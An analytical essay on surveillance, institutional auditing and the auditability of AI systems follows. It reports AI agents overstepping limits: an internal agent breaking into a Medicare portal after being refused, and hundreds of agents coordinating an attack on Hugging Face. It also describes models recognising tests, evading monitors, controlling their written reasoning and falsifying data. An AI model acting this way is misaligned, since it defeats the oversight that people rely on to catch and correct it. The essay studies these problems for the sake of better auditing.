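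The dilemma is severe because opponents are rare. Take a country of 10 million people, of whom 1,000 organise protests. A test that is right for 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag 990 organisers. It will also flag about 100,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. Suppose the police then raise the threshold, so that the test wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of non-organisers but catches only 60 per cent of organisers. It then flags 600 organisers and about 1,000 other people, and misses 400 organisers.

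A follow-up test can achieve more than Anastasopoulos and Lian allow when they conclude that better AI can only move the trade-off around. If the police ran a second 99 per cent test, using different evidence, on everyone the first one flagged, it would flag about 980 of the 990 organisers and about 1,000 of the 100,000 others.

| Method | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged |
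|---|---|---|---|
| One 99 per cent test | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| One stricter test | 600 | 400 | about 1,000 |
| Two independent 99 per cent tests | about 980 | about 20 | about 1,000 |

Together, the two tests find 380 more organisers than the strict test alone, without wrongly flagging more people. The follow-up could also be cheap. At Lermen and colleagues' $1 to $4 per person, checking all 101,000 flagged people would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000, or more if recognising an organiser is harder than naming a forum user. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that human checking creates a bottleneck. At two hours per person, human checking would occupy about 120 investigators for a year, a number that a country of 10 million could employ. If the system produced a new list of that size every week, the country would need about 6,400 investigators.

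All this depends on the two tests making independent errors, and they often won't. Suppose that a fifth of the innocent people on the first list are there because they are friends or relatives of organisers, and that the second test also reacts to those contacts. It will flag all 20,000 again, plus 1 per cent of the other 80,000, leaving the police with about 20,800 innocent people. A third test that reacts to the same contacts would hardly help. The police would also struggle to establish that a test is 99 per cent right, because they can only check it against the organisers they know about, and those never caught may behave differently.

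The dilemma is much milder when the police already have a suspect. In 2019, Moscow's metro surveillance identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone. Looking for one known face doesn't require judging the intentions of everyone else on the platform, and Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is more reliable at this kind of search.

### Behaviour as evidence

People can lie about their opinions more easily than they can disguise their movements. A man can praise the government in a survey in ten seconds, but he has to leave his phone at home each week to hide a regular meeting from his phone company, and the pattern of absences may still give him away. Payments are also hard to disguise, because people have to buy food and pay rent whatever they think of the government.

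People find ways to evade surveillance. Hong Kong protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and others have moved from public posts to private chats. As people adapt, last month's patterns become poor predictors of this month's behaviour. It is also hard to infer motives from records of behaviour. Forty phones in one flat on a Saturday night might belong to people at a political meeting or a birthday party.

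A record of what frightened people do helps predict what they will do while they remain frightened. It may not predict much once they are no longer afraid, which is when the ruler most needs the prediction. On the day before the protest, Kuran's ten neighbours go to work and buy bread in the same way whether or not they are about to join it.

The information does seem good enough for finding activists, though. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared Chinese counties that got digital surveillance systems at different times. It found that surveillance increased spending on public security and arrests of political activists, but arrests alone are weak evidence that the information was accurate. Local governments also provided fewer public goods. The paper's explanation is that a government that can identify its radical opponents has less need to buy off the whole population. David Yang's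 *AI-tocracy* likewise found that more investment in security AI suppressed later unrest.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, call the evidence from China ambiguous. Surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously, yet recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising. They acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without surveillance. This fits the idea that a state can be good at finding individuals but poor at judging the public mood.

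The objection is weaker for an actor that people do not fear. Someone who asks an AI assistant about a debt or a divorce usually wants useful advice, so they have a reason to be honest. A company, or a government in its early and popular years, can collect fairly frank records this way. If people later come to fear it, new records will be less frank, but it will still have the old ones.

### Power without accuracy

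A government willing to detain innocent people can use an inaccurate test. If it locked up everyone on the first list, it would hold 101,000 people, including 990 of the 1,000 organisers. A more accurate test would mostly benefit the 100,000 others. A government may not even need to arrest many people if the public believes it sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching.

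They argue that the bluff fails once people see the system make mistakes, and that false accusations build up anger. Their main example is China's Health Code, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. Some people had to quarantine because of a red code, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. In November that year, protests against the lockdowns broke out across the country, and on 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions.

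The protesters changed a policy, and the government's poor reading of the public mood probably helped them, because a better-informed government might have given way earlier or prevented the protests. But the authorities detained or pressured some of the participants, and the same party stayed in power. In Iran, cameras that detected women without a hijab did not stop the disobedience or prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

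An actor can therefore be badly informed and still be impossible to correct. Its ignorance sometimes gives its subjects a chance to act against it, as it did in Romania, but they cannot rely on that, and its mistakes harm them in the meantime. The welfare agency's managers have no reason to change a rule that seems to have halved complaints. The committee could tell them what is wrong, but it gets the same figures, and the claimants have learned not to write to it.

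## How outsiders lose the means to audit an institution

The welfare committee has two ways to find out that the agency's software penalises complaints. Its staff can open a sample of files or wait for a claimant to write in. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called routine inspection a "police patrol" and response to complaints a "fire alarm". They argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because patrols take time and mostly turn up nothing, whereas people harmed by a decision will look into it at their own expense.

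Suppose the agency wrongly cuts the payments of 9,000 of its nine million households, or one in a thousand. If the committee's staff inspect 1,000 files at random, they will find one such case on average, and they have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. If one wronged household in a hundred complains, the committee gets 90 complaints. Complaints are therefore a better way to detect the error, provided the households know that something went wrong. But a family whose payment falls because of a hidden score sees only a smaller payment and a plausible letter from the agency. If no family recognises the error, the committee gets no complaints, and if it has also stopped inspecting files, it cannot tell that year from one without errors.

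Inspection can work even when the victims notice nothing, but it requires evidence and people who can interpret it. Overseers can lose access to the evidence if the law keeps it secret, or lose independent evidence if the institution becomes the only supplier. Inspectors may also lack the skill or time to use the evidence, or they may be dismissed.

### Legal secrecy

Governments have some good reasons to classify information. For example, publishing a list of surveillance targets would warn the people on it. A court or committee with security clearance can still inspect classified files, but it can't tell the public what it found, so the public has to trust the inspectors as well as the agency.

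Classification can prevent people from challenging surveillance in court. Section 702, a US surveillance law, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, which also sweeps in some Americans' messages. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, human-rights groups and media organisations asked the Supreme Court to let them challenge the law. The Court refused, by five votes to four, because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so, and the proof they needed was in files they had no right to see.

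Trade secrets can have the same effect in an ordinary courtroom. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some American judges see its scores before sentencing. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this even though the company kept the program's method secret and the court could not verify it. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and ruled that a score must not determine a sentence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that anyone with statistical training and access to COMPAS could assess it, so forcing the company to disclose the method would largely solve the problem.

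Outsiders learned a good deal about COMPAS anyway. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. An auditor who has both the scores and records of what people went on to do can calculate an error rate like this without seeing the formula. Several jurisdictions have since restricted or dropped such programs. Rost therefore rates correction above accountability in this case, though these ratings are one author's judgement.

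### Relying on what the institution reports

An auditor may have to get evidence from the institution they are auditing, even where no law keeps that evidence secret. Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' models, for example, comes from documents the companies write.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models on which people build other products. Each of its 100 indicators is a piece of information that a company might publish about its flagship model, such as the sources of its training data, the results of risk tests or the number of users. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects this has.

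The average has risen and fallen over the index's three editions, but its method has changed too:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for 7, the researchers' own search for 6 | 40 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in the reports they prepared for the index. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45.5. Among companies the researchers had scored before, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, but Google,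 Anthropic and Amazon fell by only 2 to 6, which the stricter indicators could explain.

But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The drop from 58 to 40 is therefore reasonable evidence that some large developers have become less open, though it doesn't reliably show by how much.

A high score also doesn't mean that anyone has audited the company. The researchers check whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company that puts more effort into its report will score higher, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. The index doesn't measure what a company shows a regulator in private. Because it concerns flagship models, a company could score well while using a more capable model that it has not released.

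### Models that only the company uses

AI companies often use their newest models internally before selling them, a practice called internal deployment. They may have a model write software or run experiments, and their staff can learn what it is capable of months before customers or academics can try it. Some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release, but that may still be well after the company has begun to rely on it.

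Releasing an AI model doesn't give outsiders full access to it. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an interface that limits what users can do with it, and few developers published their training code. Outsiders can question such a model and study its answers, but they cannot repeat or examine its training.

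A company has sensible reasons to try a model on its own staff first. The model may be unfinished, and giving copies to outsiders makes theft easier. This would be fairly safe if the model could only affect people inside the company, but an agent with internet access can affect people anywhere.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It requested data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal refused some of the requests. The agent then found a way, without a password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

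Nobody in the Australian government noticed OpenAI's Medicare breach, which took place early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that the company began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

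OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports.

The damage seems to have been slight, since the portal holds aggregate statistics and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But when the email arrived, the government had only OpenAI's word for this. It has since begun a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency, and set up a taskforce to examine how it handles such incidents and whether anyone broke the law. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why government systems had missed the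 breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Once the agency's security staff knew where to look, they confirmed the weakness within two days of starting to test for it, so the government could verify at least part of OpenAI's account. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other sites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later timeline, however, describes an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from that institute. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agent that fails to get in sees only public data, but an auditor would still want to know about the failed attempt.

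The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It learned of this breach because OpenAI looked for it and reported it. A company that had done neither would have avoided the criticism OpenAI received, at least until someone else found the breach.

### Too few people who can check

OpenAI's review also gives an idea of how much evidence an auditor might face. An inspector who read the record of one agent run per minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,300 years to read a billion. OpenAI must have relied on software to search them, and an outside auditor would need either similar software or a good idea of where to look.

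Public bodies can also lose expertise they once had. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) describe how in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. A government automates a task because software does it faster. The officials who used to do it retire or move on, and nobody replaces them. After some years, few people remain who could judge whether a decision was right or do the work if the software were switched off. Wuttke et al. call this "failure by success" because the early gains are real and hide what the government is losing. The invented committee lost its best source this way when the last caseworker left.

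The argument is mainly theoretical, and the authors say that direct experience of AI-run public services is still rare. Their own experiment tested the opinions of people in Britain who were given descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions mentioned that officials could not assess the AI, reverse its use or let people challenge it, both trust and sense of control fell sharply. People who hear only about the gains may therefore have less reason to demand an audit.

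Lack of staff time is easier to document. Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day, and its team did not begin testing OpenAI's claim until after a weekend. That routine is reasonable for tips from hobbyists but slow if an agent is still inside the system.

AI could make some of this work easier. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for what companies had disclosed and found information they might otherwise have missed, though they still reviewed each item by hand. A parliamentary committee could do the same with the agency's files if the agency gave it access.

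### Removing the watchdog

An inspector general audits an American federal agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. On 24 January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

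Their offices still exist, and the auditors there can still open files. But whoever now leads such an office knows what happened to the previous head and may hesitate to start an investigation that the White House would dislike.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance under Section 702. It is meant to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 the administration asked its Democratic members to resign, then removed them without stating a cause (Midpage, *Travis LeBlanc v United States*, 2025). That left one Republican, too few for the quorum the board needs to act formally. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The administration argued that the law creating the board does not limit the president's power to remove members. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and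 Felten in May 2025, but the dispute continues. In November 2026 their lawyer told an appeals panel that Congress had meant the board to be independent (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator, without giving the reasons the law required. Mondaq's *The End Of Humphrey’s Executor* summarises the majority's argument that officials who use the president's authority must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters. An official nobody can dismiss may be hard to correct, but the argument works less well for a watchdog whose job includes auditing the president's own administration, because voters can only judge him on what they find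 out.

The ruling leaves an exception for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", according to the majority opinion quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The privacy board might qualify, since it reviews and advises but cannot order an agency to do anything. If it does, American law would most securely protect the independence of watchdogs that can audit agencies but not correct them. A watchdog that could impose penalties would be more useful to the public, but a president could control it more easily.

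### Where outsiders still see a good deal

The privacy board kept working after it lost its quorum. In April 2026 it published a long staff report on Section 702, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) summarises. According to the report, the number of times the FBI searched the collected data for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and the FBI followed the newest rules in 98.5 per cent of cases. The board attributed the fall partly to legal and administrative changes, so oversight may well have affected what the FBI did.

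The report also has the weaknesses described above. Classification makes one part of it hard to follow. Which companies must now help with interception is also disputed, and the board relays the Justice Department's assurance that the government applies the wider definition only to the services Congress had in mind. The Volokh Conspiracy commentary argues that the figures make a strong case for renewing the law.

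AI companies have also let outsiders examine some of their worst failures. On 26 August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published reports on the Hugging Face attack alongside OpenAI's own. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The public learned far more from these findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI, than it would have from a short company statement.

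The agents had run on OpenAI's systems, however, so OpenAI controlled access to the records of what they had written and done. Reviewers who depend on a company for its records can report honestly on everything they receive and still not know what is missing. A second set of records, held by someone else, makes omissions easier to catch. Hugging Face could supply one for its side of the attack because it had noticed the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. That disclosure also led indirectly to the discovery in Australia, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face attack.

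## How people lose the means to audit an AI system

When the programmer left the welfare agency with a copy of the scoring rules, the committee could read them and see that complaints lowered a claimant's score. Suppose the agency had instead trained a neural network on old cases to produce the scores. The programmer would then have leaked a file of perhaps a billion numbers, called parameters. The network uses these numbers in long chains of multiplication and addition to score a claim, and no single parameter stands for "has complained". A penalty for complaining might be spread over thousands of parameters that also affect other things, so the committee could have the whole file and still not know why a claimant's payment fell.

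*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes shallow opacity from standard, or "black box", opacity. Opacity is shallow when a bank rejects a credit card application without giving a reason, but could find the reason if it wanted to. A court could order the bank to explain. Opacity is standard when the bank's own experts can't explain the decision either, because the network learned its patterns from data and nobody wrote them down. Müller also argues for a "deep" opacity that experts could never remove, but the scenario only requires that they can't remove it in time to act.

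The committee could still test the network from outside by submitting 1,000 pairs of invented claims that differ only in whether the claimant has complained, and comparing the scores. If the complainants score lower on average, the committee has its evidence without needing to understand the network's parameters. This works because the network handles an invented claim exactly like a real one. But an AI agent built on a large language model takes in much more than the columns of a form, and it may pick up signs that the claimants are made up.

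### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses the worst case, in which a system always knows whether it is being tested and cares only about what happens in deployment. Such a system's probability of misbehaving in tests is unrelated to its probability of misbehaving in deployment, so good test results give the company no information about how it will behave once deployed.

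If a model recognises some tests, how much less the tests reveal depends on which ones it recognises. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises 400 of the tests and behaves well in those regardless, the other 600 still support a slightly weaker limit of about 5 in 1,000. But suppose only 100 of the tests cover the most dangerous actions, and the model recognises 95 of those. With the same confidence, the remaining five show only that it misbehaves in less than about 45 per cent of such cases.

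One reason to expect this uneven pattern is that a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model it released in September, gives two measurements of how often Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. For the first, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra produce that step afresh while another model imitated the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replays, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor,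 GPT-5.6 Sol. The second comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage. In its six artificial scenarios, the figure was 41.1 per cent of samples for Astra, against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

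Both figures count only the suspicions that appear in the model's reasoning, and a suspicion need not change what the model does. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 34 of Astra's replays for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. To test whether suspicion explained the difference, the researchers left out every task in which either model had stated a suspicion. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. Stated suspicions therefore don't explain the improvement, but Astra may have had others that didn't appear in its reasoning, and those might.

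A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may also be more reckless. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a fully simulated world, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the result is weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

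Apollo's figures are good evidence about its own six scenarios, but weaker evidence about how Astra and GPT-5.5 compare in general. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use, found that the models that rank highest can change depending on which model generated the "ordinary use" examples. It also found that prompts that get one model to recognise tests can do little better than chance with another.

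### Reasoning that reveals less

An overseer who distrusts the tests can also read what the model writes while it works. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI measures how much an overseer can learn from this reasoning, a property it calls monitorability. In each test, Astra does a task and another AI model, the monitor, answers a question about that work. For example, the testers might add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. They already know the correct answer to this question, so they can score the monitor on how often it catches the influence and how often it raises a false alarm. They also vary whether the monitor sees Astra's reasoning,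 its actions, or both.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning when it had only the reasoning, and generally did worse when it had both reasoning and actions. It did better on Astra when it had only the actions, partly because Astra's final answers more often included an acknowledgment of what had influenced them, though some of the gain came from quirks of the tests.

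Astra is harder to audit mainly because its written reasoning is more often very short or empty. Most of the gap closes when it writes at length. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. In a few tests, longer reasoning didn't help, because Astra justified its answer as if it had reached it independently when something else had influenced it.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models exam questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Following a harmless style instruction is very different from deceiving a reader, but a model that could do neither would be easier to trust.

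Astra sometimes escaped OpenAI's monitors when the company told it to carry out a forbidden task unnoticed. A stricter monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the company asked Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. A model can be both better behaved and harder to check, but some of the evidence for the better behaviour comes from AI monitors, so that evidence becomes less certain as monitoring gets harder. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

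The design of future models could make auditing harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning before producing any text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, said others might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

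### More work than people can read

Even complete and honest records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Software companies are a good place to measure this problem because a colleague normally reviews each change to a program before it is accepted, and the review leaves a record.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.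 The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

If the figures for the shares and the volume start from the same months, the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The company suffered no obvious harm, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good, or the human reviewers had never caught much. The damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and outages. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

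*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure at a much larger company, in a survey of 2,590 developers in July and August. Of those who could compare, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less difficulty keeping up, although 78 per cent of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Only 9 per cent of those invited took part, and overworked developers may have been keener to respond or less able to find the time.

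Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a code change partly by who had written it. Several told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works when they can't tell how much of the code its author has read. Nearly half of respondents said authors are now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said less often. These reviewers know the product and work alongside the authors, so they are much better placed to check the work than a parliamentary committee would be.

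### AI systems that check other AI systems

The obvious remedy is to have AI do the reading. OpenAI now runs AI monitors over all of Astra's work with software tools. For work inside the company, the monitors can alert staff, who can stop a task. AI models also did much of the testing described above. GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor in the main monitorability tests, and other models simulated the software tools.

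An AI monitor can read everything, which no human team can. But it may share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. The police in the earlier example had this problem when their two tests reacted to the same contacts.

Finding out what a monitor has missed is also hard. A person could easily read the 34 Astra replays that OpenAI's monitor flagged as severe. Suppose the monitor missed another 34 among the remaining 54,000 or so. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged replays at random would find 0.6 of them on average and, more likely than not, none. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 4,800.

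Planting violations and counting how many the monitor catches, as OpenAI did with its forbidden tasks, takes less work, but it covers only the kinds of violation that testers have thought of. It still helps to have people read a small number of cases. In one test, OpenAI's researchers read the monitor's apparent failures and found that most were disagreements with the automatic grader about details rather than hidden reasoning.

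None of this is an outside audit if the company supplies the model, the monitor and the records. A public body would at least need to choose the monitor itself and have enough access to plant its own test violations.

### When disclosure is not enough

Rost argues that transparency becomes less effective as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers. He compares six arrangements and rates each on six qualities, including accountability, resilience and whether outsiders can correct the system. The last column counts how many of these ratings are "strained" or "failing".

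| Arrangement | What limits the overseers | Would disclosure fix it? | Weak ratings out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | More devices than staff can review | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn terms like "fairness" into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | AI abilities have no physical trace to measure | No | 2 |
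| UK AI Security Institute | Models recognise tests | No | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Companies set, run and interpret their own tests | No | 6 |

A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being as clever as the engineers who built the plant. AI auditors lack comparable checks, since a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost calls the AI companies' situation "self-referential opacity" because a company has no outside overseer to whom it could disclose anything.

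The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost, who directs an institute that studies this subject, offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The main difficulty is that the most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions. American medical regulators do well because they can order recalls and have decades of experience, and the voluntary commitments are weak because the companies wrote them that way. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear analogy, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show little sign of a trend.

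The "No" entries also understate how useful disclosure is. Apollo had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent Sol. This was shallow opacity in Müller's sense, and OpenAI could have removed it by granting access. The companies' tests are also not entirely self-referential, since Apollo and AISI both examined Astra and OpenAI published unflattering findings from each. But AISI cannot compel a company to give it access or to change a model, so outside testing continues only while the companies agree to it.

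More encouragingly, Rost argues that some correction requires no understanding. A regulator with the legal power to shut a system down can do so without knowing how it works. But the regulator still needs a reason to use that power, and it may not find one if the system recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

### Whether the tools for reading models are keeping up

People have tools for looking inside a model, though Horvitz and West fear that people will understand AI less and less. Interpretability researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes an input, and look for patterns that correspond to a concept. They can then suppress a pattern and see what changes. If the welfare committee's experts suppressed the pattern for "has complained" and complainants' scores rose, they would have good evidence of the penalty. Researchers could use the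 same method against evaluation awareness, by suppressing the pattern for "this is a test" and running the test again.

The great advantage of activations over written reasoning is that a model can't avoid producing them. But they are harder to interpret, and as Rost noted, current methods identify individual features rather than explain whole decisions. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought, but admits "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring.

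AI systems might also speed up the research, if people can trust their work. Astra's results are fairly good on this point. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Evaluation awareness weakens both results. A research assistant could also do poor work on purpose, which OpenAI warns is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability by its actions alone.

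To find out whether auditing tools are improving faster than models are becoming harder to audit, someone would have to repeat the same audit on each new generation of models. An independent body could train hidden faults into some copies of a model, such as a tendency to penalize people who complain, and leave other copies clean. Auditors would get a fixed number of days to identify the faulty ones. If they found a larger share of the faults with each generation, without wrongly flagging more of the clean copies, the tools would be improving faster. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the results could overstate the auditors' ability, but a steady decline in the share they found would still be a clear warning.

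OpenAI's monitorability scores are a partial substitute. They generally fell between Sol and Astra, even when the monitor could see both reasoning and actions. This is one comparison at one company, and the monitors read only text and actions, so it does not show how well tools that read activations would have done. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to this only if they knew the limit and could measure the decline themselves.

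## How knowledge of people becomes power over them

The welfare agency could hold a complete file on every claimant and use it only to pay benefits. Its knowledge becomes power when it changes what people do, which can happen in four main ways. The agency can stop people from acting together before they start, reward or punish individuals for what they do, gain leverage over the few people whose job is to check it, and use what it knows about a person to persuade them. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

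### Stopping a protest before it starts

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people that works like Kuran's ten neighbours. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, so all 100 end up protesting.

Suppose the police arrest one person at random that morning, whose threshold happens to be k. The k people with lower thresholds still protest. But the person with threshold k + 1 sees only k protesters and stays at home, as does everyone with a higher threshold. The protest therefore has k people, and the average over all 100 possible arrests is

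(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) / 100 = 49.5

Police who know the thresholds arrest the person at 0, and nobody protests.

Rough knowledge is also useful. If the police know only which ten people are most willing to protest, and arrest one of them at random, an average of 4.5 protesters remain. If they instead arrest ten people at random from the whole group, an average of about eight remain.

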